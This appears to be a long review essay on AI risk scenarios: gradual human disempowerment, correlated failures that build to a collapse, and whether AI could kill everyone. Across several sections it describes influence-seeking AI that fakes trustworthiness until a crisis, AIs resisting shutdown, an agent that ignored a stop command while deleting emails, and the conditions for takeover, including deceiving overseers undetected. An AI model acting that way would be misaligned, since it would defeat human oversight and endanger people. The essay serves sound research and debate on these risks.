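Davidson's main objection is that the argument seems to assume either misaligned AI or a few very powerful people. Misaligned AI might just seize power. If AI is aligned, the people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers far cleverer than themselves. The advisers would warn these leaders that they were about to lose control, and the leaders could agree on a response because there might be only a few dozen of them. Davidson can imagine everyone else losing influence to this small group. But he guessed that all humans losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

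Kulveit answered that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. A finance ministry's AI would probably serve the ministry rather than the minister or the public. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. It descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century, when the king had much control over the rates and could spend the money. It still carries the monarch's title, but the monarch no longer controls what it collects. Kulveit thinks the leaders of large organizations already often serve the organization more than they control it. If government AIs were loyal to the state, the humans in office might end up approving whatever the AIs proposed. If the AIs were loyal to the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship, and many people would resist.

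Davidson then asked why the people in office wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's historical example doesn't fully answer either question. It shows that an office can keep its name after losing its power, but English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and the power went to other people. If AI took power in a similar way, there would be a visible struggle.

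Duvenaud has other reasons for doubting that good advice would be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as many did before the First World War. Governments might also limit what the public's AIs can do. Almost everyone wants AI to refuse to help build a bomb, but a government could extend the same restrictions to planning an effective protest. Ordinary people would then have weaker advisers than the officials they were trying to influence.

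How far competition would force leaders to give up control depends on how much keeping control slows growth. Suppose two companies each own a group of AIs that grows 30 percent a year, and one of them slows its growth to 20 percent because people check important decisions. After twenty years it is only a fifth of the size of its rival. But if its owners keep only the right to decide what the profits are for, its growth might slow to just 29 percent. It would then end up 86 percent as large as its rival, which is unlikely to put it out of business. Kulveit and colleagues are persuasive about the disadvantage of having people check everything, but they say much less about why owners would have to give up the right to decide what the profits are for.

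Davidson did construct a version that he found more convincing than he had expected. About twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries use AIs that don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. People get used to AIs that flatter them and keep part of what they produce for the AIs' own purposes. Anyone who complains seems to be attacking a way of life, and companies stop selling AIs that tell unwelcome truths. Davidson still thought this unlikely, partly because millions of AIs could spend years improving alignment in the meantime. This version also drops the assumption that every AI does what its owner wants.

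### Could people fix it later?

Davidson also argues that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait because the problem would develop slowly. People have to prepare for a coup in advance because afterwards it may be too late, but they could watch gradual disempowerment happen, learn how it works and use AI to help them respond.

People would respond with votes, money and the threat to stop working, but they would be losing all three. Duvenaud describes the problem as one of timing. People have a lot of influence now but are bad at coordinating across countries. AI may eventually make coordination much easier, for example by enforcing treaties that all sides can inspect, but by then people may have less influence over what the treaties contain. Davidson is probably right that researchers will understand the problem better once it has begun. But legal protections and a share of the profits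 should be easiest to win while employers and governments still need people, and few people may see the urgency during a boom.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that could start early. Statisticians could track AI's share of economic output separately from labor and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets and tax AI revenue. Developers could build AI delegates that represent people's interests and are fast enough to compete. The researchers admit that competition would work against any limits on AI, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

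### People would still own the machines

Perhaps humanity could live well without working, as a retired person can. If people own all the AI companies, they get all the profits, however little they work. Davidson adds that competition gives nobody a reason to let AIs own property, since a company can compete just as well when its AI's earnings go to human shareholders as when the AI keeps them. Even if AIs did earn wages, developers could make so many copies that the wages barely covered the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

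This objection also applies to the invented example. If shareholders can still decide where the profits from AI-directed activity go, much of that activity arguably should be counted as directed by people. A government could also give people control of half the AI-directed total in year twenty, which would raise their share from 7 percent to 54 percent, though an economy taxed that way from the start would probably have grown more slowly.

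Beren Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that owning capital may not be enough to keep humans in power. His example is the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. In an August 2025 interview, Duvenaud adds that the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and even knew many of the entrepreneurs, but still missed out on most of the new wealth. At the time of the interview, most people had no direct way to invest in private AI companies such as Anthropic. But this means that most of the gains would go to a few rich people rather than to AIs, and the aristocrats also lost their position to other humans.

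People are less secure when property is all they have. Today, a person who loses their savings can usually earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing to fall back on. In a fully automated economy, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and their income would depend on whether the state kept enforcing their rights. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that when factories and data centers matter more and human effort matters less, society has less incentive to care about people, and those who already have power become harder to displace.

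Duvenaud concedes that this is one of the vaguer parts of his case. He has no decisive argument that people couldn't live forever on a small share of an enormous economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would equal everything the world produces today. But he worries that nobody may be able to promise people that 1 percent. He compares people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single city government might create a reserve for them, but if the city spreads one house at a time, each new neighbor has a reason to take a little more of the jungle. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the possibility that AIs might also gain legal rights and property over decades. AIs would probably be good at arguing for these rights, but whether to grant them would be a political decision, and people would have to make it while they still controlled the law.

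Both sides therefore expect most people to lose economic influence unless governments act. They disagree mainly about whether a minority would keep theirs.

### Strikes, riots and regulation

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in this story hardly do anything. He finds only feedback that makes the danger worse in both Kulveit and colleagues' paper and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of how smaller AI harms could build up to a collapse. For example, automation makes companies richer, and they use the money to lobby for more automation. Real societies also have feedback that slows change, such as when automation angers people and they elect a government that restricts it.

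Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the argument for gradual loss of control assumes that technology is the main force in history and that the public only looks on. But workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organizing than the Luddites were. Jedlička can imagine politics splitting between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced.

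He also doubts that every country would go the same way. The European Union has stronger labor protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. One region might slow automation or share its benefits while another raced ahead. The disruption might even begin before the technology is ready. People who expect AI to take their jobs may act on that expectation now, just as a rumor that a bank is failing can cause the panic that makes it fail. Jedlička calls this kind of social break a "social singularity".

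Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make resistance much less effective. Duvenaud told Wiblin that unrest could even be the reason people lose their freedom. If a large part of the population had no jobs and lived on government payments, political activism would be their main way to get more money. A government might put up with occasional blockades by people who have to be at work the next day, but not with daily ones by 30 or 40 percent of the population. It would also have less reason to let people move freely, since it would no longer need them to get to work.

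Jedlička is surely right that a long decline without serious conflict is unlikely. Whether conflict would save people depends a lot on when it happens. The writers' strike put pressure on studios because they could not yet produce scripts without writers. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing Riots were often short-lived, and those workers faced human soldiers, who could at least have refused to act against them. Resistance therefore looks most promising early, while people still have work to withhold. Differences between countries would help too, unless the countries that automated fastest could dictate terms to the others.

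Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people gradually lose control of the state, perhaps until much of the military is automated, and then quickly lose the rest to a coup or a misaligned AI. He says the paper was meant to show that people could lose control even without a coup or a misaligned AI.

### When is it a loss?

Much of this dispute is about facts that nobody has yet, such as whether it is expensive to keep humans in charge of AI-run companies, whether shareholders can still redirect the profits, and whether a state that doesn't need taxpayers goes on protecting them. Some of the people who wrote the paper and their colleagues want to measure these things. Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is helping create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud is helping train AI models on text from before a certain year, such as 1930, to see how well they predict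 what happened next. Methods that worked on the past might then help forecast the effects of AI.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Davidson thinks it could be a serious mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compared with such an AI they might look like ten-year-olds trying to make major decisions. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that a society controlled by benevolent AI could be a kind of utopia.

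People can rely on AI without losing power. According to *Who's in Charge?*, an individual who follows an AI's advice loses power if the advice distorts their picture of reality or leads them to judge or act against their own values. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar point about humanity, which might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki look at whether people can still challenge decisions and change the arrangements, which they might be unable to do even if parliaments still met.

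Duvenaud partly agrees. He thinks a good future probably involves handing most decisions to AI, as long as people would approve of the results if asked. He fears that competition will determine the results instead, and that it will favor growth over things like children's laughter or family farms.

Some people reply that present-day values should not limit the future. They argue that if people a thousand years ago had fixed their values forever, the result would look terrible today. Duvenaud calls this an optical illusion, because the past looks worse by today's values the further back one goes, but a future that drifted away from those values would look worse too. Wiblin objected that if there are moral facts to discover, moral views might improve as scientific ones do. Duvenaud answered that even then, somebody would have to make sure the AIs cared about those facts, because competition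 would not ensure it.

Duvenaud's own forecast depends heavily on this question. He told Wiblin that he puts the chance of doom by 2100, from all causes, at 70 to 80 percent, where doom means that almost everything he values is gone, whether or not everyone is dead. He would put it at only 5 to 10 percent if he thought that whatever won the competition would be valuable in itself.

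## Could many smaller failures build up to a sudden collapse?

Duvenaud expects people to lose control slowly at first and then quickly. The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes such an ending. Christiano imagines a society in which AI runs most institutions and some AI systems seek influence for themselves. These systems do useful work for years. Then, during a crisis, many of them fail or act against people within a short time, and society can't recover.

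### Useful while it pays

In this story, training produces AI that seeks influence without anyone intending it. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence has reason to perform well because doing so gets it more responsibility. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worried that many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, while far fewer would match what its developers intend. But developers improve AI through small changes to systems that already work, so they might arrive at one that roughly does what they want before any system is sophisticated enough to fake it. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

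Once influence-seeking AI systems exist, they are hard to get rid of. If people give more power to the systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way for a system to gain power. Inspectors can catch a system that is faking trustworthiness only while they have some advantage over it. When AI becomes too sophisticated for humans to inspect, people will have to rely on AI inspectors, which may seek influence too.

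At first, a few systems misbehave. An automated company might take money and disappear, or a police system might start seizing resources to stop the city from shutting it down. People deal with each case and keep using the systems, because they are useful and nobody can say how large the overall danger is. Meanwhile, society becomes more dependent on them.

At some point, people could no longer recover if many AI systems failed together. Before then, people will probably shut down a system that misbehaves. After that point, a system may do better by seizing what it can, because the people and institutions that rewarded it for good behavior may soon lose control. One reader of the essay called this a treacherous turn that happens piecemeal across many systems in society. No single AI needs a decisive strategic advantage for this to happen.

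### Why the break would come in a crisis

Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, partly because society would become unable to recover during such a crisis while it could still recover in calmer times.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that influence-seeking AI systems could knock out half of a country's automated services. At first, the country could cope with losing 90 percent of them, but that figure falls by 4 points a year as people forget how to do the work themselves. In peacetime, it would reach 50 percent after ten years. If a war took away another 20 points, it would reach 50 percent after five. Between years five and ten, the systems could succeed during a war but not in peacetime.

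A crisis could also set off the failures. Suppose a cyberattack closes a port. The software that schedules trucks has never dealt with a closed port, so it sends them to the wrong cities. The software that supplies hospitals then faces shortages it has never dealt with. Each failure makes conditions less familiar for the systems that still work. Frightened people make mistakes too. Systems that had never communicated might also act at the same time, because each saw the crisis as its opportunity.

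Honest errors, betrayal and ordinary breakdowns would be hard to tell apart from the outside. Christiano thinks the main difference would appear afterwards, when people were left with powerful AI systems they probably couldn't remove.

The essay also describes a version without visible destruction. One day, military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They panic and order a response, but it depends on the same kind of systems, and by then it may be too late. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand failures like these without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on AI.

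### Ten systems or ten copies

The danger depends heavily on whether AI systems fail at the same time. If ten systems each fail in 1 percent of cases and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10^20 cases, which in practice means never. If the systems are instead copies of one model that fail on the same inputs, all ten fail together once in 100 cases.

Even a small shared weakness makes joint failure much more likely. If only a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that affects all ten, they still fail together about once in 1,000 cases. Adding more copies wouldn't help, because the common cause would affect them too. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about fleets of AI agents that share a model. Adding agents can't reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level.

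Begin, Gho and colleagues measured the effect in a small experiment, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). Ten copies of a small model from Meta bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that they always erred together. With N agents and a correlation of ρ, the group is worth

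N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten agents were therefore worth about 1.4, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/0.7, which is also about 1.4. The group chose the right answer 68 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one agent working alone. Part of the similarity came from training the models to give answers that people prefer, which raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models. All the models were small by current standards, and the questions were designed to attract popular misconceptions, so the exact figures may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

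Using models from different companies helps, but less than one might hope. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between different models, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

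Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such results depend on what a researcher counts as independence. For example, if a question has one very tempting wrong answer, people who have never met would often choose it too. That makes the 60 percent figure less surprising, but it wouldn't make the systems any safer if they all made the same dangerous mistake.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have had no interviews (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent had none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, but a good applicant whom all the models ranked too low would have had no other employer to turn to.

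Companies have little reason to avoid relying on the same models. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring method can look best to each organization that uses it, yet leave society worse off because its failures are correlated. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 80 percent of the market for the models that other companies build their products on, so a flaw in one provider's models could spread quickly. However, each provider sells several families of models with different weaknesses. Regulators are paying attention. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) expected Britain to designate major AI providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

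Uniformity also makes faults easier to repair. A developer that finds a fault in one copy can correct every copy, which would be impossible with a million human employees. But somebody has to find the fault before it does irreversible harm, and in Christiano's story some of the systems would resist correction.

Failures can also spread between systems that have nothing in common. Phone networks need electricity, and repair crews need phones to restore it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society may still have the equipment and experts it needs but no longer be able to get them to the right place. Backup systems can stop the spread if they work in the conditions that caused the first failure. A hospital's generator is little use in a long blackout if the fuel company takes orders only through a network that is down.

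### The perfect storm

A collapse might not require an influence-seeking AI. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She argues that researchers have overlooked this possibility because they usually treat social harms, such as disinformation and job losses, as a separate and less serious subject.

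Her example, the "perfect storm", takes place in 2040. Five kinds of harm have been growing for years:

- Manipulation. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
- Surveillance and loss of trust. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do.
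- Economic instability. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
- Violations of rights. AI singles people out unfairly, and many are afraid to say what they think.

None of these would end civilization alone, but they make one another worse. Surveillance provokes resistance, for instance, and governments respond with more surveillance.

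Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and people riot. Years of propaganda have left them so divided and distrustful that nobody can restore order. Minor faults in the AI that runs healthcare and communications become serious. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

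In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, the economy and the state might work better than ever but no longer serve people, whereas in the perfect storm they stop working altogether. Measures against one danger could therefore make the other worse. For example, a more reliable AI might prevent blackouts, but engineers who let it run the whole power grid would be giving up control.

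The scenario requires a lot of bad luck, because every important backup has to fail at about the same time. Jedlička also complains that nobody in it manages to push back. It is easier to believe the weaker claim that AI can make a society more fragile while improving its everyday performance. *Expert Assessment* (2025) gives the example of farming, where AI could raise productivity but expose food supplies to cyberattacks and chains of accidents.

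### Would there be warning shots?

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, accepts that an accident might help against decisive risks by frightening people into banning dangerous AI. She is less optimistic about accumulative risks, which she compares to a financial crisis.

Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its troubles didn't spread and nobody tightened the rules. But once reserves were low enough everywhere, a shock could bring down the whole system. The years without a crisis were poor evidence of safety, as a clean record would be for an AI planning a treacherous turn, but the risk in banking could grow without anyone hiding it.

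Vredenburgh also points out that the danger would remain even if AI progress halted, because companies and governments could keep connecting existing systems to one another and relying on them more.

Since accidents may not reveal the problem in time, she suggests testing whole systems for resilience. Central banks already run stress tests, which estimate what a sudden shock would do to a bank. A rough equivalent for AI would be to switch off a hospital's AI for a day, with precautions, and see whether the staff can cope. Testing a single hospital might still miss the danger, because that hospital could borrow staff from its neighbors, which it couldn't do if they all lost their AI at once.

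Another difficulty is that each decision may add very little risk. Suppose each of 1,000 new uses of AI independently adds a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe. Hardly anyone would forbid a single use over so small a risk, but together they add up to almost 10 percent. Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that governments should avoid sufficiently likely risks of very serious harm, can't settle such cases. A government applying it may allow every use when assessing each separately but forbid the whole set when assessing them together, and the principle doesn't specify which assessment to use.

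### Haste and ordinary mistakes

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety lab Apollo Research, used to expect a catastrophe roughly like the one Christiano describes, though with AI systems scheming much earlier. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), he describes a messier scenario, which is his median among futures that end in catastrophe. He also thinks the future could go very well.

In his scenario, developers can control AI well enough to make it enormously useful, but don't know how to do the same with superintelligence. They regularly catch their AIs scheming in minor ways, but keep using them because the AIs are so good at coding. At least three companies are within six months of one another. The step to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, so people still make the big decisions, but in a hurry.

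Several dangers then become serious at about the same time. A war could break out over who is ahead, someone could use AI to start a pandemic, a company or country could seize power, or an AI could take over. Everyone acts for understandable reasons and blames somebody else. For example, a company says the military wouldn't let it stop, and the military says the other country was racing.

Hobbhahn finds his own story unsatisfying because he can't tell which danger to work on. If there were five independent dangers with a 10 percent chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be 41 percent. Eliminating one of them would lower that only to 34 percent, while halving the chance of each would lower it to 23 percent. This favors measures that would reduce all the dangers at once, such as slowing the whole process down. But Hobbhahn says little about how any of these events would become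 irreversible, and his essay depends on the more detailed stories about takeovers, coups and wars to explain that.

The people in Hobbhahn's scenario are under pressure but mostly sensible. Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) argues that researchers should also consider scenarios in which people act much more foolishly. In most takeover stories, the AI has to be brilliant because its opponents are at least fairly competent. Kendiukhov thinks an AI only slightly more capable than people might win if people responded badly enough. A government might order a company to turn off its safety filters because they hurt competitiveness. A developer might skip a safety technique because it raises costs by 2 percent. Some people might openly help a misaligned AI because they found it exciting or profitable.

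He backs this up with real mistakes. At OpenAI, a bug once reversed the sign of the reward in a training run. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to make everything as explicit as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after the run finished. More recently, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab connected an AI agent to her email. It began deleting messages and kept going when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it.

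These stories make it easier to believe that a serious warning could go unheeded, but the damage in them was small and somebody did notice. Incompetence could also protect people. One commenter on the essay pointed out that AI research depends on many things working, including chip factories. A careless society might suffer a disaster big enough to stop AI development but far too small to kill everyone. Another commenter hoped for a damaging near miss that would make companies more careful.

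### What would stop people from recovering?

Societies have recovered from plagues, wars and financial crashes. For a collapse to be permanent, there has to be a reason why every realistic path to recovery would stay blocked. Sienicki and Sienicki note that missing some deadline for recovery doesn't make a collapse permanent.

Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is much more connected than earlier civilizations were. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This connectedness is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent. A worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected countries to send help, which might slow recovery without making it impossible.

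Survivors of a collapse would also be safer in many separate groups, because a drought that ruined one group would leave most of the others unharmed. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Luisa Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, there would be only about a 1 in 3,000 chance that all of them would, as long as their fates were independent.

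Even if people survived a collapse, though, they might not recover from it. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people have already used up the most accessible coal and oil, that a small population would make slower technological progress, and that nobody knows whether a second scientific revolution would follow. In a later post, Rodriguez says extreme and lasting climate change is probably the biggest reason recovery might stall, because it could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. But in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on the subject, says he considers an unrecoverable collapse unlikely. The step from collapse to permanent collapse therefore looks like the weakest part of the perfect storm scenario.

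Christiano's story has a better answer, because some of the AI systems that helped cause the collapse would still be there. They could stop people from rebuilding, and the survivors' fates would be correlated again, since the same systems might be able to reach every group. But they would face Sable's problem of keeping the data centers running. A collapse severe enough to leave people helpless could shut the AI systems down as well, and a milder one would leave people with the means to fight back. To stay in control, the systems would have to keep their own power stations and factories running while everything around them failed, which requires far more automation than causing the collapse.

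## What would make the loss permanent or kill everyone?

Even a collapse worse than any in history could leave many people alive. If 99.99 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people died, about 820,000 would remain, roughly the population of San Francisco. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of humanity to leave fewer than 5,000 people.

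A claim of extinction therefore needs a separate argument. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans. A disaster with 820,000 survivors would fit that description but would not be extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki break the route to extinction into steps and ask what could block each one. An AI system does something dangerous, the effects spread, nobody manages to stop them, and civilization suffers a catastrophe. For extinction to follow, survival and recovery must also fail. A well-stocked refuge on a remote island might prevent that final failure, though it would not prevent the catastrophe itself.

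A policy can reduce existential risk while raising the share of catastrophes that would be existential. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a fifth of catastrophes would be existential, so the existential risk is 2 percent. A new safeguard then prevents most of the milder catastrophes and half of the existential ones. The chance of catastrophe falls to 3 percent and the existential risk falls to 1 percent, even though a third of the remaining catastrophes would be existential.

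### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They had based the hypothesis on people being too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and excluded any disaster that left survivors.

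They examined three threats:

- Nuclear war. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive.
- Engineered pathogens. They couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them afterwards.
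- Deliberate alteration of the climate. They concluded that this could make the whole planet uninhabitable, which makes it a true extinction threat. But they found it unclear what AI would contribute.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) adds that the researchers considered combinations of methods. A method that leaves survivors when used alone might leave none when used with another. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

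According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

Vermeer's team did not confirm its hypothesis, although his article is skeptical in tone and he opposes halting AI development. The team found one threat it couldn't rule out and another it called a potential falsification. The hypothesis was also fairly easy to defend, since a scenario could be quite likely without being conclusive.

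In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligence would not have to limit itself to the three methods RAND considered. It also argues that an AI could take control first, which requires far fewer deaths. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its figures killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million, and led the country to surrender. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

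A commenter reasonably replied that the critics should have named a method RAND had missed, but the point about control doesn't depend on a new method. An AI that already ruled the world would no longer need to hide, and nobody could stop it from reaching isolated communities. The Dutch regained their independence after five years because other countries were still fighting Germany, but after a worldwide takeover there would be no other countries to help.

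### Killing on purpose and killing as a side effect

An AI would not need to hate people to kill them deliberately. It might do so because they could switch it off or build a rival. This motive weakens as the number of survivors falls. A few thousand people living by hunting and fishing would be little threat to an AI with an army of robots, and it might not bother to look for them.

Indifferent AI systems could kill everyone as a side effect if they had enough power. If they kept expanding their industry and had no reason to leave room for people, they could take the land and energy that people need to live, as the companies in Critch's Production Web do. A change in the atmosphere or the temperature would reach everyone, so the systems would not have to hunt for survivors.

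Heat from energy use might be enough on its own to kill everyone. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which today amounts to about one six-thousandth of what Earth absorbs from the sun. If AI systems got their energy from fuel or nuclear reactors and doubled their use every year, then in under 13 years they would be producing heat as fast as Earth absorbs it from the sun. People could not live on the planet by then. At 2 percent growth a year, reaching that point would take about 440 years. How soon people would die therefore depends heavily on how fast the machine economy could grow.

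Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That conclusion applies to the three threats they studied, which did not include unlimited industrial growth. But people would see a side effect on this scale coming and try to stop the machines, so AI systems would probably have to defeat people first. An AI that was at first indifferent to people might then have a reason to kill them on purpose.

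### Could the machines run without people?

Sable spares people at first because it needs them to keep its data centers running. An AI would no longer have that reason once it was part of a self-sufficient AI population. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence as a set of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair power lines, mine raw materials, make chips and solve problems nobody had met before.

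In January 2026 Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave it less than a 10 percent chance of existing within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never exist.

Cotra and Lee explain the difference in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because the AI that controls them isn't good enough, and she expects that to improve quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too, because robots lack the human hand's sense of touch, and a robot that has to go back to the factory every week to replace a worn-out elbow motor can't replace a person who can work for decades.

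Lee also expects the last few tasks to be the hardest to automate. A company that has automated 99 percent of a job can hire somebody for the rest, so it has little reason to automate that too. If the job is at a mine in Chile, that person has to be there. Much of what workers know also isn't written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on valuable jobs like these, and that more capable AI could learn the others by trial and error.

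An AI could attack before it had learned to maintain and replace everything it needs to keep running. Power stations would soon need attention, but chips can last for years, so an AI with a large stock of them could learn to make more later. This would be risky, because a mistake could destroy the AI, but it might take the risk anyway if it thought people were about to shut it down.

Cotra guesses that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. She wants researchers to track that number, because if it fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI could perhaps find enough people to pay or coerce. Lee thinks an AI could direct a society of willing workers wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. By his estimate, this would take tens of millions of workers.

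AI systems could take over while they still depended on human labor. They would then have a reason to keep people alive, but not to let them make decisions. Workers might refuse to cooperate, which would give them real power as long as they could organize and the systems could not replace them.

Robots gradually remove this protection. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving AI adversaries. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes machines that can just barely do all the work of producing AI alone from machines that do it better without people than with them. AI needs to meet only the first standard to survive human extinction. By the time it meets the second, she expects every country to depend on a fully automated military and a takeover to be trivial.

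### Would an AI spare people?

Even an AI that cared only slightly about people might let them live, because it would give up very little by doing so. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually get from space.

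He thinks it about 85 percent likely that AIs would have at least a small reason to keep people alive. For example, they might have picked up some concern for humans in training, or expect to meet aliens who would reward them for it. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small reason would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, be locked in a race with one another, or never get around to acting on it. Together these figures give almost a 70 percent chance that people survive the expansion for this reason.

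People could still die in the takeover itself, and an AI might have a reason to kill them. Overall, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25 percent chance of extinction, and on average about half of all people would die. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

One commenter put the chance that AIs would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, reasoning that developers who made an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover too. This reasoning seems too strong, since training could give an AI some concern for people alongside much stronger goals.

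A better objection is that an AI could care slightly about people in two different ways. It might be willing to give up a billionth of whatever it has for them, or it might value humanity as much as it values one extra solar system. Only the first kind of AI would spare people if doing so meant giving up a whole galaxy, which could be about a billionth of what an AI might eventually reach. Greenblatt's argument works only for the first kind, and nobody knows which kind training would produce, if it produces either.

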